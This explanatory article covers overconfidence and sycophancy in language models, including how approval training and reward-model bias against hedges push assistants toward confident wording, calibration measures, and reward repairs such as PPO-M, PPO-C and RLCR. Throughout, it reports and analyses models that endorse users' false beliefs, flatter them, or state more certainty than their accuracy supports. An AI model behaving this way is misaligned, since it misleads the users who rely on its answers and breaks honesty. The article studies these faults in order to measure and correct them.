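# Overconfident phrasing, sycophancy and training for approval in language models

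## Confident wording, agreement with the user and training for approval

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on them. Researchers have documented two recurring faults in these models, overconfidence and sycophancy. Overconfidence means that the assistant sounds surer of its answers than its accuracy warrants. Sycophancy means that it sides with, validates or flatters the user when evidence and judgement do not support doing so.

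A common explanation for both overconfident phrasing and sycophancy is that developers train assistants to produce answers people approve of. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 researchers for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 88.7% agreed that such training is the main cause of sycophancy. This figure measures opinion, and the survey did not cover the causes of overconfidence. The two faults might share a cause, one might be a form of the other, or they might have little in common except that they occur in the same products. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some vocabulary and one formula.

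### Four replies to one mistake

Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks an assistant about it. The capital is Canberra. Here are four possible replies.

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | "I'm certain the capital is Sydney." | "I think the capital may be Sydney." |
| Disagrees with the user | "I'm certain the capital is Canberra." | "I think the capital may be Canberra." |

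The replies within a row make the same claim and differ only in their epistemic markers, the phrases that signal how sure the speaker is. "I'm certain" is a strengthener, while "I think" and "may" are hedges. Only the city changes within a column. Experimenters use minimal pairs, which are two answers that differ only in the feature under test, to find out which feature people react to. An assistant can also leave out markers and write "The capital is Canberra", which readers tend to take as confident.

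Both replies that name Sydney are sycophantic, even though the second is hedged. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define a model's sycophancy as the average rate at which it endorses the user's position on prompts where that position is false. This definition does not depend on wording. One of the two confident replies is correct, so counting confident replies is not a way to count sycophantic ones.

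Whether agreement counts as sycophancy depends partly on whether the user is wrong. Ye and colleagues asked researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Agreement with accurate beliefs scored −0.59, while the highest score, 2.13, went to dropping a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user objects. The term also covers behaviours that have little to do with facts, such as unwarranted praise, so a test's results depend on which behaviour it measures. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tested caving to factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on one that tested social validation.

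### Three things called confidence

"Confidence" also has several meanings. It can mean the wording of an answer, as in the table. It can mean stated confidence, which is how certain a model says it is when asked ("80% sure"). It can also mean consistency. A language model draws each answer at random from a set of probabilities, so the same question asked ten times may produce Canberra seven times and Sydney three times. Someone who sees only one of those answers can't tell how consistent the model is, however the answer is worded.

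Measures of a model's confidence agree poorly with one another. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put factual and mathematical questions to five small models of the Qwen2.5 family. Stated confidence had almost no relation to how consistently the models answered or to signals read from their internal activity (a pooled rank correlation of 0.086, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation). Even two forms of stated confidence were only weakly related, with ratings from 0 to 100 correlating at 0.126 with choices from five verbal labels. Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet in more than a quarter of those cases the same model declined to answer when a wrong answer lost points and a pass did not.

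The largest of those models has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied wording instead, in 13 models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They allowed for each model using words such as "perhaps" in its own way. For each marker, they computed how consistent the model's answers were, on average, when it used that marker, then checked whether this average held on other questions. For GPT-5, this average was off by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 for new questions from the same dataset, and by 0.26 for other datasets. The ranking of markers from least to most sure looked stable across tasks until Liu and Cohan removed the sentences with no marker. The correlation between rankings then fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether a model hedges at all appears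 to give some information about its confidence, but its choice of hedge adds rather little. Liu and Cohan instructed the models to mark their uncertainty, so the results could differ for unprompted hedging.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 80% confidence in each of 100 answers and 80 are right, it is calibrated. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

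Models give many different levels of confidence, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the questions. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE (some versions square the gaps). For example, if a model answers 60 questions at 90% confidence and gets 75% right, the gap is 15 points. If it answers another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 55% right, the gap is 5 points. The ECE is then 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

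A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) note in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a system guessing at random between two options, always with 50% confidence, has a perfect ECE. Something similar happened with the Qwen2.5 models. After a calibration step, their stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement between samples did (0.033 against 0.068), but it separated right answers from wrong ones only about half as well, because the ratings clustered around the models' average accuracy.

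A phrase such as "likely" also has to be converted to a number before anyone can check it. Tian and colleagues tried two conversions on the version of ChatGPT available in mid-2023. One used the probabilities that 123 people attached to each phrase, and the other used the model's accuracy when it chose that phrase. On science exam questions, the ECE was 0.166 with the human probabilities and 0.064 with the model's accuracy. Much of the apparent miscalibration therefore arose because the model's use of the phrases didn't match what people take them to mean. Readers still face that miscalibration, because they have only the human meanings to go by.

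### How training for approval works

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, then trains it on examples of good replies to requests. The resulting model can already hold a conversation, and later training starts from it.

Next comes the approval signal, meaning any training signal that records whether people liked an answer. In the standard pipeline, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the model produces two replies to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a score. The usual fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices as follows:

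probability that people pick A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

With equal scores the probability is 50%. With a lead of 0.5 it is about 62%.

In the last stage the model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the model towards higher scores. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit. A reward model has errors, and, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model that maximises the learned score alone may exploit them. The objective is therefore the average reward minus a penalty, β (beta) times the distance between the model's current probabilities and those of the starting model. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities.) Setting the derivative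 of this objective to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one, gives the policy that RLHF aims at:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the products by their total makes the probabilities sum to one again. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small β lets the reward dominate. (Shapira and colleagues use the inverse convention, so a large β in their paper gives the reward more influence.) Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which trains toward the same target without a separate reward model.

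Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, every such answer scores 0.5 more than every alternative, and β is 0.25. The multiplier is exp(0.5 / 0.25) = exp(2), or about 7.39. The weights are 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.22 for agreement and 0.70 for everything else, so the trained model agrees 2.22 / 2.92, or about 76%, of the time. A lead of 0.5 corresponds to people preferring the answer 62% of the time, so a fairly mild preference among raters has made a minority behaviour the usual one. At β = 1, the same preference would have raised agreement only to 41%.

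The calculation is idealised, because practical algorithms only approximate the formula and real answers of one type do not all score alike. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training raises a trait exactly when the trait correlates positively with the exponential of the scaled reward among the starting model's own answers. Under light training, this depends on whether answers with the trait score higher on average. Heavy training can reverse the direction of the change, because a few extremely high-scoring answers can outweigh the average. The result also depends on the starting rate. With the same advantage of 0.5 and β of 0.25, a trait present in 1% of answers reaches only about 7%.

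### Four hypotheses about the link

The simplest proposal is that the same approval signal increases both agreement with the user and confident wording, because raters like agreement and dislike hedges. If so, reward models should score both behaviours higher in minimal pairs, and both should be more common in the finished model than in the instruction-tuned one.

A joint rise would not prove it, because a trait can become more common without being rewarded. Suppose that 25% of a model's replies agree confidently, 5% agree with a hedge, and 70% disagree, half of them confidently, so that 60% of all replies are confident. If training rewards only agreement, with the same reward of 0.5 and β of 0.25, the share of confident replies rises to 75% because most of the model's agreeing replies were already confident. Only scores on minimal pairs can show whether the wording itself was rewarded.

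A stronger claim is that confident wording is itself a way of pleasing the user. If so, the assistant should sound surer with people who sound sure themselves, and less sure with people who show a liking for caution. The experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues rated such mirroring, where a model's confidence follows the user's certainty whatever the evidence, as fairly sycophantic (1.40 on the scale to 3). But an assistant that is equally confident with everyone isn't mirroring its users. It may still please them with a fixed manner that people like on average, but then the claim predicts nothing beyond a common approval signal.

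Overconfidence and sycophancy might instead have separate causes. Tian and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning pushes probability towards the most preferred answer, whereas a calibrated model's probabilities would match how often each answer is right. If the model described earlier, which answers Canberra in 70% of samples, is trained with a reward advantage of 0.5 for Canberra at β = 0.25, the share rises to about 95%, though the model has learned nothing new about Australia. On questions where the favoured answer is right only 70% of the time, that consistency is overconfidence, and it doesn't depend on any user's opinion. The reward doesn't have to come from human preferences either. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for training on automatically checked correctness, with only the source of the reward changed. If the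 causes are separate, overconfidence should appear in models that never received an approval signal, and treating one fault should leave the other roughly unchanged.

The last possibility is that sycophancy makes some wording less confident. People dislike being flatly contradicted, so training that rewards pleasing the user may soften disagreement into "I think the capital may be Canberra". The experts surveyed rated a similar behaviour, hedging in ways that favour the user's leaning, as mildly sycophantic (0.92). If so, training against sycophancy should make an assistant sound more confident when it corrects someone.

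This opposition can exist alongside a general preference for confident answers, and the combination is easy to miss. For example, a model might agree with its users half the time and word 60% of its replies confidently, whether it agrees or disagrees. If approval training raises the confident share to 80% of agreeing replies and lowers it to 40% of disagreeing ones, and the model still agrees half the time, the overall share stays at 60%. An experimenter who reported only that average would conclude that training had no effect on wording.

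## How raters and reward models score confident and hedged answers

If people or reward models score "The capital is Canberra" above "I think the capital may be Canberra", RLHF will push a model towards the first wording, although both replies name the right city. Two research groups looked for such a bias in models from 2023 and 2024, and both found one that would make assistants sound surer. Their results are less clear on whether expressing certainty raises a reply's score or whether the bias comes only from lower scores for expressing doubt.

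### Epistemic markers in nine models from 2023

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested nine models that were publicly available between June and November 2023: three from OpenAI (including GPT-4), three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. They used 284 four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Each model received each question with 49 different instructions, for a total of 125,244 queries. One instruction only posed the question, eight asked for step-by-step reasoning, 24 asked the model to mark how certain it was, and 16 asked for both.

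When models were given only the question, 5% of their answers contained an epistemic marker. The share rose to 16% when they were told to give reasoning and to 65% when they were told to use markers. Strengtheners then appeared in 20% of answers on average and hedges in 14%. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than hedges, Claude 2 was more balanced, and the smallest LLaMA-2 and Claude Instant used more hedges.

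Of the answers with a strengthener, 47% were wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 68% of the time and random guesses would be wrong 75% of the time, so the markers carried some information, though far less than "I'm certain" implies. The 47% figure needs some caution because the models used some of those strengtheners because they were told to. Eight of the 49 instructions explicitly asked for expressions of certainty, and another eight asked for expressions of doubt.

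Zhou and colleagues then gave the same instructions to models from earlier training stages in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families. Base models, which have had only pretraining, used more hedges than strengtheners, and the RLHF versions did the reverse. For LLaMA-2, they compared the base model only with one that had both instruction tuning and RLHF, so either step could have caused the reversal. The GPT-3 family includes a model with instruction tuning but no RLHF, and it still used more hedges than strengtheners. This suggests that RLHF caused the reversal, but the evidence comes from only one family.

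### Scores for plain, strengthened and hedged replies

A reversal during RLHF suggests that the reward favours certainty. Zhou and colleagues tested this with an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a project that built a public chat assistant. The model scored replies to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", which used 30 common openings such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

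Hedged replies scored lowest, as the common explanation predicts, but replies with strengtheners scored well below plain ones. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry rule, the gap of 3.21 between plain and strengthened replies means people would choose the plain one 96% of the time, and the gap of 2.67 between strengthened and hedged replies means they would choose the strengthened one 94% of the time.

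The preference data behind this reward model are less lopsided than its scores. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and strengtheners in four public datasets that pair chosen texts with rejected ones. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred hedged texts 8% less often than strengthened ones and 9% less often than plain ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones.

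Annotators penalised hedges and gave no bonus for strengtheners. They rewarded something closer to leaving out doubt than to sounding authoritative. Compared with a plain statement, "I'm certain" lost about as much as "I'm not sure". The reward model ranked the three styles in the same order as the annotators but scored them much further apart. Part of that difference must come from the test, since the datasets contain whole replies that differ in many other ways, and a hedge or strengthener is a small part of each.

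Those other differences also give reason to doubt that annotators dislike hedging itself. In the nine models, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and strengthened ones 53%. If the texts in the preference data follow the same pattern, an annotator who cares only about correctness will reject more hedged texts than strengthened ones without noticing the hedges. The counts fit both this explanation and a dislike of the wording. The reward-model probe comes closer to comparing texts that differ only in how confidently they are phrased, but it tested one small model on one kind of question.

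Under the RLHF formula, a model can come to favour strengtheners over hedges even if strengtheners earn no bonus. Suppose a starting model, asked to mark its certainty, gives 40% plain answers, 20% strengthened ones and 40% hedged ones. Let plain answers score 0.5, strengthened ones 0 and hedged ones −0.5, with β at 0.5. After training, the shares are 76%, 14% and 10%. Strengtheners have become rarer but now outnumber hedges, which were twice as common before training. A penalty on hedges is therefore enough to produce the reversal. A general preference for plain statements would also explain why the finished models used so few certainty markers unless asked to.

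### How readers take a plain statement

Leaving out markers would matter less if readers took a plain statement as neutral. To test whether they do, Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game about the capitals of obscure countries, which participants were unlikely to know. Participants chose between relying on the answer of an AI agent called Marvin and looking the capital up later. In the first version, 25 people saw 106 questions, each with the opening of Marvin's reply (such as "I'm certain it's…") but not the city, so they could judge only by the wording.

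Readers relied on strengtheners 89% of the time, on plain statements 86% of the time and on hedges 10% of the time, so they treated plain statements as confident. The reward model, however, scored plain statements far above strengtheners. If it simply rewarded sounding certain, the two styles should have scored about the same, so something else about "I'm 100% certain it's…" must have lowered the score. The phrase may just be wordy or unnatural in answer to a simple question.

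Zhou and colleagues then had new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, players made the right decision in 97% of rounds. A second group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. These players decided correctly in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, although Marvin was perfectly calibrated by then. They also came to rely on hedged answers more often than the first group did, perhaps because the confident errors had made all the markers seem less informative.

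A third group saw five correct answers that Marvin had hedged. Their accuracy fell to 66% at first, then recovered to 98%. In this game, the initial drop was larger than the one caused by misplaced certainty, but players recovered from it more fully. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the worst-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who clicked at random, so ordinary users may do less well in every condition. Even so, annotators who mark down hedges are pushing models towards misplaced certainty, which had the more lasting effect on these players.

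### Confidence ratings on identical answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, kept the wording of an answer the same and varied the confidence rating attached to it. They used RewardBench, a test set for reward models in which each prompt has a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") reply. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of a reply, drawing high ratings at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. An instruction before the prompt asked for such a rating and explained the scale. They compared four kinds of reply pair.

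| Condition | One reply | The other reply | What a sound scorer would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Chosen, no rating | Rejected, no rating | The chosen reply |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen, low rating | Rejected, high rating | The chosen reply |
| Chosen with confidence | Chosen, high rating | Chosen, low rating | The high rating |
| Rejected with confidence | Rejected, high rating | Rejected, low rating | The low rating |

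Leng and colleagues ran the test on ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO, a language model trained by direct preference optimization, whose probabilities can serve as a reward. Without confidence ratings, both models usually scored the chosen reply higher than the rejected one. When the rejected reply had a high rating and the chosen reply a low one, they scored the rejected reply higher much more often. When the two answers were identical, they gave a higher score to the one with the high rating, whether the answer was good or bad. Every other reward model in the study showed the same bias to some degree, and the bias was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a rating.

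The last condition matters most, because a high confidence rating on a good answer is not a fault. Even there, "rejected" means only that the reply was worse than the one it was paired with, and a correct but clumsy reply may deserve a confidence rating of 9. It is also unclear what the raters behind these reward models wanted. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets hardly ever contain confidence ratings, so a reward model must have picked up its bias from something else in the data. It might have learned from hedged sentences, or a "2" at the end of a reply might resemble a bad mark.

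This result is consistent with the finding that strengtheners earn no bonus. Leng and colleagues compared identical answers with high and low confidence ratings, but did not compare a high rating with no rating. A penalty for doubt would produce their result even if certainty earned no reward.

### Does the bias reach the trained model?

Leng and colleagues next asked two instruction-tuned models, Llama3-8B and Tulu-2-7B, to rate their confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions. They also tested versions of these models that had gone through preference training, either RLHF or direct preference optimization. The instruction-tuned models' ratings were spread over the scale, while those of the preference-trained versions clustered at the top.

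Training that raises ratings does not necessarily worsen calibration, because it can also raise accuracy. Leng and colleagues compared Llama3-8B after instruction tuning and after PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. They used six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In nine of the twelve comparisons, expected calibration error (ECE) was lower after PPO, which means calibration improved, although they write that PPO worsened it. For Mistral-7B, the second model they trained, ECE rose in most comparisons, though usually by less than half a point.

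The table shows results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The AUC column gives the probability that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings do no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

| Training of Llama3-8B | ECE (points) | AUC | Accuracy |
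|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 20.8 | 0.589 | 71.8% |
| PPO | 17.3 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| PPO with requests for ratings | 22.2 | 0.511 | 77.5% |
| PPO-M | 12.1 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 4.6 | 0.584 | 77.0% |

Ordinary PPO raised accuracy by almost five points and lowered the ECE by more than three. For the third row, Leng and colleagues added the request for a rating to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so that the unrepaired reward model scored the ratings too. The ECE rose to 22.2 points, and the ratings had almost no relation left to correctness. In nine of the twelve comparisons for Llama3-8B, this version had a higher ECE than ordinary PPO.

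That contrast is better evidence for a harmful reward than the comparison with instruction tuning. Both runs used the same reward model, and its bias clearly did damage when the language model produced ratings for it to score. In ordinary PPO the prompts did not ask for ratings, so the bias had little opportunity to affect training.

Much of the overconfidence was there before RLHF. An instruction-tuned Llama3-8B that had not been through RLHF got 12% right on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when it had to answer without writing out its working. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 86 points. To be that far off, it must have rated its confidence near the top of the scale on almost every question. Training for approval may still have influenced it indirectly, if its instruction-tuning examples included replies from assistants that had been through RLHF.

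A 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues seems to conflict with Leng and colleagues' result. In RLHF models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, they found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, often with about half the ECE. But they compared two measures of confidence in the same finished model, whereas Leng and colleagues followed one measure through training. RLHF can raise a model's stated confidence and distort its answer probabilities even more, so that stated confidence is still the better calibrated of the two. Wording seems to be a separate matter from both measures. Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's choices more varied and can offset overly sharp probabilities, but when Zhou and colleagues raised it, the models still used more strengtheners than hedges.

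### Two repairs to the reward

If a biased reward causes part of the problem, correcting the reward should reduce it. Leng and colleagues tried two corrections, neither of which requires knowing the correct answers.

The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. Leng and colleagues took about 2,500 pairs of replies from each of twelve preference datasets, choosing pairs with a clear difference in quality where the data allowed it. They made four versions of each pair by giving the chosen and the rejected reply a high and a low rating in turn. Then they trained the existing reward model further to minimise this loss, where R is the score and σ(x) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a lead of x:

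loss = −log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

Suppose a reward model scores a high rating 2 points above a low one on every reply. The first term is then only 0.13, because a high rating suits a good reply. The second is 2.13, so training works almost entirely to stop the model from scoring high ratings above low ones on bad replies. After this step, the reward model for Llama3-8B favoured low ratings on rejected replies and still distinguished chosen from rejected replies about as well as before. PPO then ran as usual with the corrected scores.

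The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It first strips the rating from the reply and scores the bare answer, which gives r. It compares r with a running average, a, of recent scores (each new batch counts for a tenth of it). With the model's rating s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the final reward is:

reward = r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5)

If the average is 0 and an answer scores 1, a confidence rating of 10 raises the reward to 2 and a rating of 2 lowers it to 0.4. If the answer scores −1, a rating of 10 lowers the reward to −2 and a rating of 2 raises it to −0.4. High confidence therefore increases the reward for answers that score above average and reduces it for those that score below.

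Both repairs lowered the ECE, the measure they targeted. On CommonsenseQA, it fell from 17.3 points to 12.1 with one and 4.6 with the other. For the maths problems, Leng and colleagues report that PPO-M reduced it by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. General ability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the Llama3-8B versions got 8.00 with PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. Combining the repairs brought no further gain.

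The AUC results are less encouraging. PPO-C raised the AUC above that of ordinary PPO in only seven of the twelve comparisons for Llama3-8B. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it had the lowest ECE of the five versions when the model answered directly, but its AUC was 0.486, so its ratings were slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Much of the improvement in calibration must have come from lower ratings for right and wrong answers alike. A version of PPO-M for direct preference optimization did better, raising the AUC in all twelve comparisons for Mistral-7B.

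PPO-C also encourages extreme confidence ratings, because its reward is linear in the rating. A rating of 10 maximizes the expected reward if the answer is expected to score above average, and a rating of 0 does if it is expected to score below. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to rate an answer 7 when it has a 70% chance of being right.

Both methods can still reward sycophancy, because they teach the model to be confident when it gives the kind of reply people prefer. If people prefer replies that agree with them, a false but agreeable answer counts as good, and the repaired reward will encourage the model to state it confidently.

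### Newer reward models and model judges

All these reward models date from 2024 or earlier. Developers now also use general language models as judges, and a judge's bias can enter training just as a reward model's can. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two purpose-built reward models and four language models acting as judges, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o wrote opposing replies to 24 prompts about values, such as whether family is important, and rewrote each reply in 16 styles that varied in confidence, length, reading difficulty and warmth. When given no information about the user, the reward models and judges tended to favour verbose and confident replies.

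Questions about values have no answer key, so confidence could not be a sign of correctness here, as it might have been in the older preference data, and the result is therefore a useful complement to Zhou's counts. The study had no neutral style between confident and unconfident, so it is unclear whether confidence helped a reply or a lack of confidence hurt it. The preference also depended on what the models were told about the user. When Ghate and colleagues supplied only the relevant facts about what a user liked, the best models picked the matching reply more than 99% of the time. (A high figure was expected, because the study kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 did this perfectly.) With a full profile, accuracy stayed at about 75% or below, and when a user's values and preferred style favored different replies, the models tended to follow the style.

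The best sign that an assertive tone can itself raise scores comes from job applications. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models write 5,500 cover letters for real CVs and job advertisements. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the letters from 1 to 10. Pagan and colleagues measured 19 features of each letter and estimated how much each contributed to the scores. All nine evaluators rewarded "dominance", a measure of how far the wording conveys being in control. Those that rewarded it most tended to reward energetic language least, a pattern the study calls "confident but composed".

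Dominance had a minor influence, with less weight than the two strongest features, the letter's fit to the job advertisement (average coefficient 0.83) and readability (0.30). The estimate comes from a regression, not from rewriting letters to change only their dominance, so letters with assertive wording may have been better in ways that the other 18 features missed. Cover letters are also expected to sound assured, and the facts they report are seldom in doubt. An evaluator that gives higher scores to applicants who write "I led the team" may not do the same for an assistant that writes "I'm certain it's Canberra".

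### The charge of indifference to truth

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues on philosophical grounds that RLHF makes language models indifferent to truth. According to DeVilling, raters prefer replies that seem helpful and complete and mark down those that admit ignorance. Training on these choices teaches a model to assert things whether or not it has grounds for them, such as the current time in Tokyo when it has no access to a clock. DeVilling writes that "truth carries no gradient" in RLHF, because the reward measures only the impression a reply makes. The paper compares this with Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which is speech produced for its effect by someone who does not care whether it is true. Frankfurt distinguishes this from lying, because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it.

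The evidence partly supports the premise about raters. Reward models give lower scores to expressions of doubt, and annotators chose hedged texts less often, for whatever reason. The older evidence gives less support to DeVilling's claim that raters also reward confidence, since strengtheners did worse than plain statements with both the annotators and the OpenAssistant reward model. The Tokyo example fits this evidence well enough, because the model states a time plainly without claiming to be sure.

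The conclusion that the reward has no connection with truth is too strong. Raters often prefer correct answers, so a reward model that learns from them will favour correct answers too, though imperfectly. In Leng's experiments, ordinary PPO raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on maths problems with step-by-step reasoning from 55% to 74%. Some of that gain may reflect better-formed answers, but it is hard to explain if the reward has no connection with truth. The repairs also count against the stronger claim that overconfidence is a structural consequence of RLHF, because they kept the whole procedure and changed what the reward favoured. This is close to DeVilling's proposal to collect preferences that reward well-placed doubt.

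DeVilling makes a stronger case for separating calibration from honest wording. A model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right is perfectly calibrated, but it might still phrase every answer as "The answer is X". Anyone who trusts those answers will be wrong 30% of the time with no warning. The trivia game supports this, since players relied on plain statements almost as readily as on "I'm sure". DeVilling proposes reserving plain assertions for answers above 90% confidence and adding a qualification such as "though I'm not certain" between 60% and 80%.

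Whether users rely on a qualified answer depends heavily on how the qualification is worded. In Zhou and colleagues' first test, hardly anyone relied on an answer that began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely certain, maybe it's", while 68% relied on "It is likely it's" and 44% on "I think it's". A user who reads the first phrase will probably discard the answer even if it has a 70% chance of being right.

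## Overconfidence from rewards for correct answers alone

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions with known answers, without using human ratings of its replies. A program compares the model's answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. RLVR is the standard way to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. If a model is overconfident after such training, raters who dislike hedges can't be the direct cause.

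### What a correctness reward leaves out

RLVR doesn't penalize wrong guesses. A model with a 20% chance of correctly naming an obscure capital gets an average reward of 0.2 by guessing and 0 by writing "I don't know". False certainty isn't penalized either, because "I'm certain the capital is Sydney" and "I think the capital may be Sydney" both get 0.

Training on a reward model that scores hedged answers lower, as the OpenAssistant one did, would make hedging less common. A correctness reward gives the answer "Canberra" a 1 whether it is hedged or stated confidently. Under the RLHF formula, answers with equal rewards keep the same proportions relative to each other, so a model that words 60% of its correct answers confidently will still do so after training.

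The overall share of confident answers can still rise. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right, and it phrases 60% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones confidently, so that 45% of all its answers are confident. With β at 0.25, training raises the share of right answers to 98% and the share of confident answers to 59%. Accuracy rises far more than confidence, so the model has not become overconfident on that question. But it may become overconfident on questions outside the training set if it carries over the more confident phrasing without the gain in accuracy.

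### A reward with a price on false confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that confidence counts. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. With "correct" equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

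The squared gap is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. A model that is right at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and one that is wrong at 90% loses 0.81. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
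| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The model earns the most by stating its confidence honestly. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the reward. (PPO-C's linear reward has no such peak.) The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It can't gain from giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, because that earns exactly 0.

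### What the two rewards did to one model

Damani and colleagues trained two copies of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one on correctness alone and the other with RLCR. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the models often had to answer without the evidence they needed. They tested the models on HotpotQA and on six other sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

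| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE (points) | HotpotQA AUC | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE (points) | Other tasks: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

Correctness training lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose by 23 points. The model also became more confident. After training, it was wrong on 37% of the questions and its average Brier score was 0.37, which is what a model with that error rate gets by stating 100% confidence every time. The base model's average confidence was at most about 93%, since the expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed, so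 the added confidence made calibration worse.

Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, and their results support a weaker version of that claim. When the model was trained on 15,000 maths problems instead, its ECE on unrelated tasks rose from 45 points to 49. With two other starting models, the ECE barely changed: it stayed at 48 for OLMo-2 and went from 28 to 29 for Qwen3-8B. The result also depends on how the model is asked for its confidence. The correctness-trained model never stated a confidence during training, so the researchers added a sentence to the end of its output to get one. When they told it to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on the other tasks was 39 points, about the same as the base model's.

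These numbers are stronger evidence that correctness training does little to remove existing overconfidence. The base model's 53 points are more striking because nobody had trained that model on an approval signal, though its pretraining text may have included replies from RLHF-trained assistants. The model also followed instructions poorly, so its ratings are a rough measure.
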